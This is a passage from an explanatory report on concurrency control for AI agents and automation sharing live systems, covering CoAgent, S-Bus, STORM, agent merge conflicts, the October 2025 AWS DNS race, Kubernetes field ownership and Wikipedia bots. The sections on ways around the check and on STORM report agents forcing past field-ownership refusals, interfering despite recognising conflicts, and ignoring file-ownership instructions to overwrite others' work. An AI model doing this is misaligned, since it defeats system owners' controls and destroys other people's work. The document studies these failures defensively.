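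Both methods assume that programs finish in milliseconds, whereas an agent may hold locks for minutes or risk losing minutes of work. Lyu and colleagues replayed the canary case under each method, in separate runs with their own timings. With locking, both agents read widely at the start and so held shared locks on most of the cluster. The repair agent could not change geo because the canary agent had locked it, and the canary agent could not add a deployment to a list that the repair agent had locked. About 16 seconds in, they were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The system cancelled the canary agent's work and restarted it, and the agent then had to wait for the repair agent to finish. With optimistic control, the canary agent completed its task but failed the final check, because the repair agent had changed three deployments that the canary agent had read. It lost about 32 seconds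 of work.

The researchers also ran ten pairs of tasks, ten times per method. Half came from AIOpsLab and half from WorkBench, a simulated office with calendars, emails and customer records.

| Method | Canary case | Speed on ten pairs (taking turns = 1) | Token cost (taking turns = 1) | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 50.2 s, correct | 1 | 1 | no time saved |
| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong | about 1.5 | about 1 | only 13% of trials passed |
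| Locking | 53.1 s, correct | 1.04 | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic retry | 63.7 s, correct | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per trial |

Tokens, the units of text a model processes, determine most of the cost of running it. With optimistic retry, the agents were slower than if they had taken turns and cost almost twice as much. Locking gave correct results but saved almost no time.

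The original tasks never interfered with one another, so the researchers built a partner for each one to produce a textbook conflict. The 13% therefore should not be read as a forecast. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that neither locking nor retrying is always better for agents. The better choice depends on how often they collide and whether waiting is worse than starting again. Where collisions are rare, optimistic retry may add very little overhead.

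Apart from the delays, optimistic control is hard to use on a live cluster because it normally keeps a program's changes in a private buffer until the final check, and a live cluster has no such buffer. An agent debugging a service has to apply a change to see what it does. Locking has a related problem after a deadlock, because somebody has to undo what the cancelled agent already did.

### Splitting the work or copying the workspace

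Agent tools more often avoid the problem by keeping agents apart, for example by giving each agent its own objects to change. Lyu and colleagues note that Claude Code's agent teams tell agents to work on separate sets of files. But the repair agent and the canary agent conflicted even though they already kept to separate objects.

The same thing happens in code. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that writes main.py, which calls a function named f_A in utils.py. Meanwhile, another agent tidies up utils.py and renames the function func_A. Each agent has edited only its own file, but the program no longer works. Splitting the files between agents also requires knowing in advance which files each task will touch, which is hard when the agents plan as they go.

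Copying the workspace goes further by giving each agent a private copy of the code and combining the copies at the end. Some evidence supports this approach. Yang and colleagues cite results for a system called CAID, in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, compared with 57.2% for a single agent and 55.5% for agents sharing one workspace.

Combining the copies is where the overlap comes back. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, studied 33,596 pull requests that coding agents opened in 2,807 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. The researchers then took one such pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two with Git, the version-control program that most software projects use. For the 716 pairs that they could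 still test, the results were:

| Pair of pull requests | Pairs tested | Pairs with a merge conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the same agent product | 601 | 19.8% |
| From different agent products | 115 | 41.7% |

"The same agent" here means the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex for both pull requests, whether or not one person requested both. Pairs from different products are probably the closest available stand-in for agents whose sponsors don't know of each other, though one developer may well use two products. Pairs from different products made up only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs. The study did not control for differences between repositories, so the gap between 19.8% and 41.7% may partly reflect the kind of project that attracts several products.

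In about 42% of the conflicts, either one agent had deleted a file that another had changed, or both had created a file with the same name but different contents. Some of these pairs may have been two attempts at one task, of which the maintainer wanted only one. Those conflicts would be harmless, though the agents would still have duplicated work.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found a higher rate in *AgenticFlict*. They simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests into the main code, and 27.67% had conflicts. The sample included only unmerged pull requests, and a conflict is one reason not to merge, so the rate for all agent changes is likely to be lower. Their comparison by size is more useful, with conflicts in 9.9% of pull requests that changed about 2 lines and nearly 30% of those that changed about 25. Short tasks and early merging should therefore reduce conflicts, whoever set up the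 agents.

Merge conflicts are milder collisions because Git stops the merge until somebody chooses a version, whereas the customer database kept the last save without warning. But Git compares text, so it would merge the renamed function and the file that still calls the old name without reporting a conflict. The published rates leave out these conflicts, which are the most like the canary case. Copying also doesn't work for a running cluster or a live customer database, because there is only one of each and customers are using it.

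### How CoAgent repairs a run

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, which lets agents work at the same time on the live system and corrects the results afterwards. It relies on an ability that ordinary database programs lack. An agent can judge whether a change matters to its plan and redo only the affected part.

1. At launch, CoAgent gives the agents a fixed order. The final result has to match what they would have produced by taking turns in that order.
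2. Each tool that an agent may use comes with a list of the objects it reads and writes. Where possible, it also has an undo routine, registered in advance. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves a copy of the contents.
3. The agents work in parallel, and their changes take effect immediately. When an agent reads something, CoAgent shows it the changes of agents ahead of it in the order and hides those of agents behind it.
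4. If an agent changes something that an agent behind it has already read, CoAgent sends that reader a message with the new value. The reader decides whether its work depended on the old value and, if so, corrects the steps that did.
5. If changes to one object arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent uses the undo routines to reverse and reapply them. Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, wait until every agent ahead in the order has finished.

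In the replay of the canary case, the repair agent came first in the order. When it repaired geo, CoAgent notified the canary agent, which reread geo, changed the canary's image with one command, and kept the rest of its work. The canary agent finished this correction 6.4 seconds after the repair. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, one second longer than with no coordination.

The agents need a fixed order because, with messages alone, they could keep correcting their results forever. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y, another must set y to half of x, and both numbers start at 8. If the agents act at once, both numbers become 4. Each agent then learns that its input has changed and corrects its result to 2, then to 1, and so on. If the agent responsible for x comes first in the order, it ignores later changes to y and leaves x at 4. The other agent learns that x is now 4, sets y to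 2 and stops. This gives the same result as taking turns.

CoAgent finished the ten pairs of tasks 1.4 times as fast as having the agents take turns, and used 1.15 times as many tokens. It was about five percentage points less reliable, because in 5 of 100 trials an agent received a message and misjudged whether it mattered. The agents used DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model, so a stronger one might do better. But every trial had only two agents, and the researchers were evaluating their own system.

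Lyu and colleagues say that no stronger model would have acted differently in the original canary run, because every step was correct when the agent took it. That seems too strong, since the repair agent saw the canary in its closing check and a more thorough agent might have looked at its image. But such a check works only if it happens after the other agent has acted, and an agent that doesn't know about the other can't arrange that. Yang and colleagues argue that better models won't make concurrency control unnecessary, because with enough agents a conflict becomes almost certain however good the model is. Their argument is about how often conflicts happen, and it doesn't show that good agents would handle them badly. The 95 successful trials with CoAgent suggest that agents can handle conflicts quite well once somebody tells them what has changed.

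### Agents outside the common layer

CoAgent's guarantee also requires every action on the shared system to go through one of its registered tools. This was easy to arrange in the experiments because one research team launched both agents, but sponsors who don't know of each other have no such arrangement.

Suppose the operations team runs the repair agent through CoAgent, while the release team's canary agent sends its commands directly to the cluster. CoAgent has no record that the canary agent read geo, so it does not notify that agent of the repair. If only the canary agent uses CoAgent, CoAgent records the read but not the repair. In both cases the canary keeps the bad image, as it would with no coordination. Separate CoAgent installations for each team would not help either, because they would have separate records and no common order.

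Lyu and colleagues make it easier to join the layer. Agents that manage servers usually have a command line, which can do almost anything, and CoAgent cannot reliably determine what a command reads or writes. So they added an agent that builds registered tools on request. Over 71 AIOpsLab tasks, it built 25 tools. Agents that used them completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a command line, and took about 20% less time. This gives a sponsor a reason to adopt the layer that is unrelated to other agents, but both sponsors would still have to adopt the same one.

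*S-Bus* requires less of the agents. It is a program between the agents and a shared store that logs each agent's requests and rejects a save if anything the agent read has since changed. One of its tests closely resembles the canary case. Four agents each designed one part of a data pipeline and read all four parts. Without the check, 590 of 639 saves (92%) relied on an outdated version of another agent's part, although no two agents wrote to the same part. With the check, none of 638 saves did.

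S-Bus also addresses the silent overwriting that occurred in all 20 trials of its small test on one shared entry. In a larger test, four agents each made ten changes to a shared entry. Without checks, 10 of the 40 changes survived, and with checks all 40 did, though the paper notes that both results follow directly from the rules of the two methods. With checks, agents had to retry rejected changes, and the median run took 131 seconds, compared with 38 without them.

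Keeping every change can also be the wrong goal. When four agents edited one shared plan, all 90 final versions contradicted themselves with the checks on, compared with 77 of 90 with the checks off. For example, a plan might first set the share of equities at 65% and then at 60%. A language model judged the plans, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones, but the explanation is plausible. S-Bus can make sure that each agent has seen the others' changes, but it cannot decide which change should prevail where they overlap.

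S-Bus also cannot record everything that an agent relies on. Only 26.1% of agents' references to shared entries followed a request in the same step. Agents mostly worked from what was already in their context. Keeping the log for a whole session closed most of that gap, but the log still misses anything an agent learns by another route, such as a direct database query.

The same condition appears in a more formal paper, *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026), which describes a method that checks an agent's data, evidence, policies and authority together at the moment of a change. The prototype was fast, adding an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each change. But He and Yu prove their guarantee under several assumptions, including "writer participation", meaning that the programs that change the data have to follow the protocol too.

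Agents whose sponsors don't know each other still share the cluster. Every change to a deployment goes through the cluster's own interface, whichever team sent it, so a check built in there would cover both agents. The interface handled every step of the canary case, but nothing in it specified that the canary's image was meant to match geo's. Somebody could add a rule that a canary must have the same image as the service it copies. The cluster would have to apply the rule when the canary starts to receive traffic, because the two images still matched when the canary agent created the canary. Condition checks of this kind raised no false alarms in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. But they depend on somebody having thought of the right condition beforehand, and in those tests they missed all five hazards that the stated conditions did not cover.

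## Checks made by the shared system: the AWS outage of October 2025 and Kubernetes field ownership

Many programs that change a shared system check for themselves, before starting work, that the change is safe. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, began with such a check. The programs that collided were conventional automation without language models, and one team was responsible for all of them.

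### Three programs with the same job

DynamoDB is a database that AWS runs for its customers and many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up a name such as dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a machine's numeric address. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so software keeps them up to date.

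A program called the planner monitors the load balancers, the machines that spread requests across the database's servers. It regularly writes a plan for how much traffic each one should get. Another program, the enactor, takes the latest plan and changes the records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service, to match. AWS runs three enactors in separate zones, all doing the same work on the same records, so that updates continue if one breaks down.

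AWS had deliberately given the enactors completely overlapping write permissions, and it intended the newest plan to prevail. But each enactor applied that rule to itself, checking only once, before it began, that its plan was newer than the last one applied.

The enactors also used a lock, which Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team described in a conference talk (automatic transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). An enactor claims the lock by creating a small text record in Route 53 with its machine's name and an expiry time. Each batch of changes begins by deleting that record, specifying the exact contents the enactor has stored for it, and then recreating it. Route 53 carries out a batch completely or not at all, so if another enactor has taken the lock in the meantime, the deletion fails and nothing changes. An enactor that cannot get the lock waits and tries again.

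### How the address disappeared

On the night of 19 October, one enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell far behind. The plan numbers below are illustrative (Howard used 110 and 145 in his talk).

| Step | Delayed enactor | Another enactor | Plan that customers are sent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks that plan 110 is newer than 109, which is true | | 109 |
| 2 | waits for the lock | applies newer plans, up to 145 | 145 |
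| 3 | gets the lock and applies plan 110 | starts deleting very old plans | 110 |
| 4 | | deletes plan 110 | none |

The lock worked throughout. The delayed enactor held it when it wrote plan 110, so Route 53 accepted the write. At the time of the write, Route 53 checked which enactor was writing but not the age of the plan, which was what mattered.

AWS ran the clean-up because every update builds a complete new set of records, and it did not want to run out of them. It kept recent plans so that engineers could switch back to one. Howard's team had expected that an older plan might sometimes replace a newer one, which was harmless because another enactor would soon install a newer plan. The team had not expected a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it while customers were using it.

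If the planner produces r plans per hour, an enactor that is D hours late applies a plan about rD generations old. If the clean-up deletes plans more than K generations old, the danger begins when

rD > K.

With K = 30, for example, a half-hour delay is enough at 60 plans an hour, while at 12 plans an hour the delay has to reach two and a half hours. Howard said the race would not have been discovered if the planner had produced fewer plans, and that most plans came from routine changes that were not urgent.

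### Repair

The next plan should soon have repaired the record. But each update also copied the plan in use into a rollback record, as part of the same all-or-nothing batch. No plan was in use, so there was nothing to copy, and the enactors' code could not handle that. None of the three enactors could apply any plan until people intervened.

DynamoDB's address disappeared at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Engineers identified DNS as the source by 12:38 AM and restored all the records by 2:25 AM, and customers could reconnect over the next fifteen minutes as old DNS answers expired. Howard said that much of the team's repair tooling relied on a working enactor. Hundreds of alarms also went off, and engineers took fifteen minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Services that depend on DynamoDB took much longer to recover, and AWS's virtual machine service was not back to normal until 1:50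 PM. In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely counts 14 hours in all and mentions problems at Signal, Slack and Zoom.

AWS switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide, and promised to fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans before switching the automation back on. According to Howard, the team had a validated fix by 22 October and installed it in a first region by 24 October. By 28 October the fix was running everywhere and the automation was back on.

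The collision happened even though one team wrote all the enactors, knew that they overlapped, had decided which plan should win and had added a lock. Gergely thinks it should have been easy to foresee that one enactor might get well ahead of the others. That may be too harsh, because the team built a formal model (a mathematical description of every state the system can reach) after the outage and found that the original design was free of the race, which later code changes had introduced. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) concludes that a formal model at the design stage would not have caught the fault. It also points out that the spare enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing batches and the rollback record were all meant to make the system more reliable.

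### Version numbers

The delayed enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the enactor acted on it. The Friday agent made much the same mistake with customer 4417 when it sent back the discount it had read seventy seconds earlier.

Checking again just before writing makes a collision less likely but can't rule it out. Kleppmann (2016), in a post about locks, explains that a program can stall between its last check and its write, and that the write itself can be delayed on the way. He cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds. Only the system that stores the data can rule out a collision, by making the check part of the write.

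The simplest way to do this is to give each record a version number that goes up with every change. In a conditional write, the writer sends back the number it read, and the database makes the change only if that number is still current. AWS's *Optimistic locking with version number* uses the example of a shop with 10 bananas in stock, at version 1. Suppose two agents have read this record, and one has sold 3 bananas and the other 4.

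| Agent | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| sold 3 | store 7 bananas as version 2, if the version is still 1 | accepted |
| sold 4 | store 6 bananas as version 2, if the version is still 1 | refused, the version is now 2 |
| sold 4, after reading again | store 3 bananas as version 3, if the version is still 2 | accepted |

Without the condition, the database would have ended up with 6 bananas while the shop had 3. In the case of customer 4417, the same check would have rejected the Friday agent's save, and the agent would have found the 10% discount when it reread the record.

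The version number an agent submits has to be the one it received with the data it reasoned about. If the agent's tool fetches the latest number just before saving, the check always passes and the system saves the 5% anyway.

Retries also need more care. AWS's example program reads the stock again and subtracts the same quantity, which is correct however often the stock has changed. But a tool that automatically retries "set the discount to 5%" would cause the lost update that the check had just prevented. So the agent has to see the new value and decide whether its change still makes sense.

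AWS recommends the method where conflicts are infrequent and retrying takes little work. In the canary case of Lyu and colleagues, optimistic control discarded an agent's whole task, so retrying took a lot of work. When a system refuses to save a single record, the agent usually loses much less work, since it can keep everything except the step that used the old value.

*S-Bus* includes a load test of such checks. Of 472,750 attempts to save to contested entries, the stores rejected 427,308, or about nine in ten, and allowed no silent overwrites. At 95% confidence, that puts the true failure rate below about 7 in a million (3 ÷ 427,308). Two of the three stores tested were PostgreSQL and Redis, which many companies already use, so a company may not need a special product. When writers compete this heavily, the checks keep the data correct but cause a great deal of repeated work.

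### Tokens that only go up

A version check tests whether the data has changed since the writer read it. Kleppmann's post is about a different danger, a writer that keeps acting on a lock it has lost. Locks usually expire, because a crashed program would otherwise hold one forever. An agent might take a five-minute lock on a customer's record and then wait seven minutes for a manager to approve a discount. By then another agent may hold the lock.

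His remedy is a fencing token, a number that the lock service increases every time it grants the lock. The client sends its number with each write, and the storage system records the highest number it has seen. In his example, one client gets the lock with token 33 and stalls. The lock expires, and another client gets it with token 34 and writes. When the first client resumes and sends its write, the storage system rejects it because 33 is lower than 34.

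Clients should send the token with reads as well as writes, and Kleppmann asks for it on every access under the lock. Suppose the client with token 34 has read the file but not yet written to it when the write with token 33 arrives. If only writes carry tokens, the highest token the storage system has received is 33 or lower, so it accepts the old client's change, which the new client then overwrites. If reads carry tokens too, the storage system has already received 34 and rejects the old client's write.

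AWS's plans already had an order, so their numbers could have served as tokens. A storage system that checked the numbers would have rejected plan 110 after accepting plan 145. Route 53 does not compare numbers this way, but the enactors' locking method could probably have had the same effect. If every batch also had to delete a record naming the plan in use, a batch that tried to delete the record for plan 109 would have failed. The enactor would then have checked again and found that its own plan was out of date.

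### Field ownership in Kubernetes

Version numbers protect a whole record, which can be stricter than necessary. If one agent changes a customer's phone number while another changes the discount, the second save fails even though the two changes are compatible. *Server-Side Apply*, a page in the official Kubernetes documentation, describes a finer check in which a writer sends only the fields it intends to set, along with its name. The cluster merges these fields into the object and records which writer manages each one. Anyone who asks for this ownership information can see it, though the standard command-line tool, kubectl, hides it by default.

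If a writer then tries to change a field that another writer manages, the cluster refuses the change. The writer can respond in three ways:

- Force the change. The new value goes in, and the writer becomes the field's only manager.
- Give up the field by sending the request again without it. The existing value stays.
- Share the field by sending the value that is already there. Both writers then manage it, and neither can change it without meeting a conflict.

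Field ownership works separately from permissions. Both writers need the same permission, the right to patch the object. The record of managers shows who set a value, which the permission table does not. For customer 4417, the record would have listed the quote agent as manager of the discount from 10:00:40, and the system would have refused the Friday agent's 5%.

An owner here is only the name of a program that set a value, not a person responsible for it. If nobody has decided which of two agents should control a field, the refusal doesn't settle the question, but it does report the conflict to at least one of them.

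### The autoscaler and the deployment file

Kubernetes users know the problem best from conflicts over replicas, the number of running copies of a program. A team's deployment file includes the line "replicas: 3", but the team also turns on an autoscaler, which adds copies when the load rises and removes them when it falls.

LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) shows how the older method, which kubectl still uses by default, can undo an autoscaler's change. In its example, a command that stands in for the autoscaler and uses the same route raises the live number of copies from 3 to 5. Someone then applies the unchanged file again during an upgrade, and the number drops back to 3 without a warning. The older method compares the file with the version that kubectl last applied and with the live object. Nothing in that comparison shows that another program chose 5 for a reason. The file still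 specifies 3 copies, so kubectl restores 3, even if traffic requires 5.

With server-side apply, the autoscaler becomes the manager of the replicas field when it changes the number. The next attempt to apply the file fails with an error that names the field and its manager. The team can then delete the replicas line from its file and let the autoscaler set the number.

If the team deletes the line before the autoscaler has changed the number, nobody manages the field any more, and Kubernetes resets it to the default of one copy. The documentation therefore suggests either waiting for the conflict or using a temporary manager. To do the latter, the team applies a small file containing only "replicas: 3" under a made-up manager name, such as "handover-to-hpa", and then deletes the line from its main file. The temporary manager keeps the number at 3 until the autoscaler first changes it, and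 then disappears from the record.

### What a refusal does for agents

This kind of check suits agents whose sponsors don't know of each other because, unlike CoAgent, it doesn't require the sponsors to join anything or agree on a common order of work. The release team's agent can discover the operations team's agent by trying to change a field that agent owns. The error message names the other writer, so the release team's agent can tell its sponsor which writer it conflicted with.

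However, the name is only useful if each agent has its own. The writer chooses the name, and kubectl uses "kubectl" by default. The cluster treats two agents that both keep the default as one writer, so it reports no conflict between them, and they can delete each other's settings. If one agent sets the image and five replicas, and the other then applies a file with only an image, Kubernetes treats the missing line as "kubectl" giving up control of the replica count and resets it to 1. Agents that share a machine account cause the same confusion, but losing settings is worse than having an unclear log.

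The best evidence on how agents deal with refusals comes from *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, which presents a system called STORM. Several agents work in one shared folder of code, and STORM rejects an agent's edit if any file it has read has since changed. The rejection includes the current text, a list of changes and a short reservation on the file, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's edits. STORM was tested on 16 Python projects whose code had been removed, leaving only the tests. The table gives the average share of tests passed per project.

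| Model | One agent | Up to four agents, separate copies | Up to four agents, checked edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

Agents whose edits were checked beat agents with separate copies on every model, so they evidently coped with having edits refused. They did not always beat a single agent, but they did on all three models when the researchers pooled the tests, which gives large projects more weight. By the researchers' rough measure, the checks accepted 81.2% of edits with up to four agents but 67.1% with up to eight.

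The researchers also instructed agents to keep to their own files, without enforcing this. The agents often broke the rule and silently overwrote each other's work, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 they did no better than agents with separate copies. An enforced check therefore seems to work considerably better than an instruction. But STORM's agents could edit files only through STORM's tool, which gave them no way to override a refusal.

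### Ways around the check

Kubernetes does let writers override a conflict, and the first remedy listed in the error message is to run the command again with a flag that forces the change. This reminds a person to think, but an agent trying to finish its task may well treat it as the next step. The agents in ClashBench often interfered even when they had recognised the conflict. The official documentation may also encourage forcing, because it strongly recommends that controllers, the automated programs that manage a cluster, always force changes to objects they own. An agent could easily consider itself a controller. No published study seems to have measured how often agents use the flag.

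Forcing can also override more than the agent intends. In an account published by Kubernetes (2022), a developer complains that kubectl either forces nothing or forces everything, although the underlying interface allows a choice for each field. An agent with a good reason to override one field might therefore override several. Lists carry a similar risk because Kubernetes treats many of them as a single field. LearnKube gives the example of a security certificate's list of domain names. If one agent manages a list containing a shop's address and another forces through a list containing only the help desk's address, the shop's address disappears.

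An agent may also bypass the check without meaning to, because Kubernetes checks for field conflicts only when a request uses server-side apply. In a LearnKube example, an ordinary patch command changes the replicas from 3 to 5 while another writer manages the field. The command succeeds, and the new writer becomes the field's manager. An ordinary update can also erase the record of managers. Helm, a widely used installation tool, began to use server-side apply by default for new installations in version 4, released in November 2025. Existing installations keep their previous method unless someone changes it.

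The system owner can't close these routes through permissions alone, because server-side apply and the ordinary patch command need the same permission. The owner could add a rule to the cluster that inspects each request from an agent's account and rejects forced or unchecked changes. Alternatively, the owner could give agents access to the cluster only through a tool that always uses server-side apply, always sends the agent's own name and has no force option. This must be their only access, since an agent that also has a command line can bypass the tool.

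Outside Kubernetes, such checks are less common. HTTP has had a version check for individual resources since 1999, as *S-Bus* points out, but the application has to support it and the agent's tool has to use it. The sales company's customer database, like many business applications, has no such check. DynamoDB has one, but AWS's *DynamoDB and optimistic locking with version number* warns that it does not work as expected with global tables, which keep copies of the data in several regions, because the last write overwrites the others when changes coincide. Global tables also let customers reach their data through other regions during the October outage.

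Finally, a check on each field accepts changes that are fine separately but harmful together. Suppose a program runs in 3 copies that each reserve 2 GB of memory, on a cluster with 64 GB. One agent prepares for a sale by raising the number of copies to 12, which on its own would need 24 GB. Another agent, investigating a crash, raises the memory per copy to 8 GB, which on its own would also need 24 GB. Together the changes need 96 GB, so Kubernetes can't start all the copies. Neither agent gets an error, because they changed different fields.

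STORM has the same weakness with code, because a check on file versions does not show whether two edits make sense together. Its agents therefore write a one-line comment above each block they change, with their name and what they intended. In the memory example, a note beside the replicas field, such as "12 copies for Friday's sale", could have warned the other agent if it read the note before making its own change.

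## Wikipedia's bots: a register of automated editors with named operators

Wikipedia has let programs called bots edit its articles since its early years. They repair links, undo vandalism and move articles between categories. Volunteers write and run the bots independently, so the operators are often strangers to one another, whereas a single team wrote all of AWS's enactors. Most bots are conventional programs, not AI agents.

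Almost any Wikipedia account can edit almost any article, so W(a) is nearly the whole encyclopedia for every bot, and comparing permissions would flag every pair of bots as overlapping. Editors instead record each bot's purpose and who is responsible for it.

### What a bot needs before it may edit

Each language edition sets its own rules. For the English edition, Wikipedia's bot policy includes these:

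| Rule | What it requires | Does it expose an overlap before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The bot edits only under its own account, with a name that marks it as a bot | No, but it makes edits traceable |
| Named operator | The bot's page names the operator's account, and the operator repairs any damage | No, but others know whom to ask |
| Approval for each task | A public request states precisely what the bot will do | Yes, if somebody who knows the other bot reads it |
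| Trial | The bot makes a few edits while people watch | Sometimes |
| Speed limit | At most 20 edits a minute without explicit approval | No, but it limits the damage |
| Opt-out tag | The bot may skip pages that carry a certain tag | No, somebody has to notice the problem first |
| Blocking | Any administrator can block a bot that lacks approval or exceeds it | No |

Operators can choose whether to honor the opt-out. They are identified by their Wikipedia account names, which may be pseudonyms, but anyone who sees a bot misbehave can write to its operator's account, and the policy requires operators to reply promptly as a condition of running a bot.

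Approval is the most useful step for finding overlaps early. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, reviews each request in public, and anyone else can comment. Each approval covers one task, and a completely new task usually needs another request. At the sales company, a similar request would have described the quote agent's follow-up emails, and the sales manager could have read it before setting up the Friday agent.

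However, the group accepts overlap and can quickly approve duplicates of existing tasks without a trial. This makes sense for a task such as correcting a link, because the result is the same whichever bot does it first. A company whose agents send emails or issue refunds would instead need to review duplicates most closely.

Trials probably miss many overlaps. A participant in a 2008 discussion on the bot policy's talk page said a typical trial was 50 or 100 edits. Such a trial reveals a collision only if the other bot visits the same pages before the trial ends, and some bots return to a page only every month or two. The discussion began because an editor had discovered that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. That rate, about eight edits a minute, is well within the present limit of twenty.

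After approval, the bot normally receives a flag that lifts some technical limits and hides its edits by default from the list of recent changes. The flag spares people thousands of routine entries, but it also makes them less likely to notice two bots undoing each other's work.

When a bot makes an edit at another user's request, the policy requires it to verify that user and disclose the name, typically in the edit summary, the short note that accompanies each edit. The log then contains the names of both the bot and the user, much as it can with a delegation token.

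### Counting bots that undo each other

Two studies from 2017 used Wikipedia's public edit history to measure how often bots conflict and reached very different conclusions. *Even good bots fight*, by Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, examined every edit in 13 language editions over roughly the first ten years, 2001 to 2010, and counted reverts, which are edits that undo another edit by restoring an earlier version of the page.

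To find reverts, the researchers computed a hash of the page's full text after each edit. A hash is a short code that is the same for identical texts. If the hash after edit 12 matches the hash after edit 9, edit 12 has restored the earlier version, and the researchers counted this as a revert of whoever made edit 10. They identified 6,627 accounts that might be bots, mainly by their names, and confirmed 1,549 of them, along with their owners. Wikipedia's rules on names and operators made this much easier.

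Over the ten years, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with 3 for human editors. Bots averaged 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. But bots make far more edits than people do, and Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts. The gap between German and Portuguese also disappeared once they accounted for how much the bots edited.

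They then looked at how each dispute developed. If r_i is the number of times that editor *i* reverted editor *j*, and r_j the number of times that *j* reverted *i*, then

imbalance = |r_i − r_j| / (r_i + r_j)

reciprocity = turning points / (r_i + r_j − 1),

where a turning point is a revert that the other side follows with one of its own. Two bots that take strict turns for 41 reverts have an imbalance of 1/41, or about 0.02, and a reciprocity of 40/40 = 1. If one bot reverts the other 41 times without an answer, the imbalance is 1 and the reciprocity 0.

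By these measures, bots answered each other's reverts more often than people did, but slowly, with a typical gap of about a month. People had three typical gaps: two minutes, a day and a year. The researchers attribute the bots' slow pace to their working through articles systematically and having to observe speed limits. Some disputes between bots lasted for years, though a person who watched one of the pages for a week would probably have seen nothing unusual.

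The number of reverts between bots rose over the decade, and the share of bot pairs that reverted each other did not fall. Tsvetkova and colleagues took this as a sign that owners had not become faster at identifying conflicts. They thought the disagreements probably arose because volunteers ran bots individually, "without a formal mechanism for coordination with other bot owners". They also described the bots as "gated and monitored" and noted that disagreements were a small part of their work. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. In 2013 many editions moved these links to Wikidata, a shared database, and the researchers believed the move had ended the conflict.

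### Maintenance that looked like conflict

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) used the same kind of data but also examined what the bots had been trying to do. Geiger and Halfaker had both taken part in Wikipedia for more than ten years, so they could read its logs expertly. Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, and this may have inclined him to defend it.

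A dataset of reverts between bots in seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016 contains 924,945 reverts, of which 561,936 were in articles. Half of the reverts in articles came more than 62 days after the edit they undid. In 93.9% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot on that article.

The researchers next read individual cases closely, along with the bots' approval requests and the discussions about them. They found recurring kinds of work and wrote more than 60 text patterns to recognise them from edit summaries. After sorting the reverts in bulk, they checked by hand a random 1% of each large category and 100 random reverts from each smaller one. They then refined the patterns and repeated the process until few reverts remained unsorted.

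| Reverts between bots in articles | English | German | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between language editions | 49.4% | 95.5% | 91.8% |
| Double redirects | 45.2% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Other routine work | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Identified fights | 1.4% | 0.03% | none |
| "Revert" in the summary | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Not classified | 1.1% | 2.6% | 4.9% |

A redirect is a page that forwards readers from one title to another. When an editor renames an article, its old redirects still lead to the previous title, which forwards readers a second time. Bots fix this by pointing the old redirects to the new title. In 2009 an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around the dash, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This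 restored the old text, so it counted as a revert of Xqbot. Both bots used the same code for the job, and only the human editors disagreed, over the spacing of the dash.

Addbot produced the largest apparent conflict, undoing 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days in March 2013. It was removing links that Wikidata had made redundant. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had asked the Bot Approvals Group for permission on 14 February and received it within two days. He also published a page showing where and when the bot would run. Someone who saw only the log would have taken the removals for an attack on years of other operators' work.

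Geiger and Halfaker estimated that no more than 4% of reverts in articles were real conflicts. This upper limit counts every revert that they had identified as a fight, that they could not classify, or whose summary contained the word "revert". They then kept only those made less than 180 days after the original edit, by pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page. This left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%.

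Even with the same filter, the log is a poor way to detect fights. By their counts, 30,642 quick, repeated reverts passed the filter, and about nine in ten of these were routine maintenance. The researchers may also have missed some fights, since nearly all those they identified (1,722 of 1,732) were on the English edition, which they knew best.

### How the real conflicts ended

The study describes several real conflicts in detail.

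| Bots | What went wrong | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot, 2010 to 2012 | Mathbot wrote links in a longer form, and FrescoBot shortened them | Somebody raised it on a discussion page, and a developer fixed it |
| RussBot and Cydebot, 2009 | An administrator told Cydebot to rename a category but left a redirect that sent RussBot the other way | RussBot's developer noticed, removed the redirect and wrote to Cydebot's developer |
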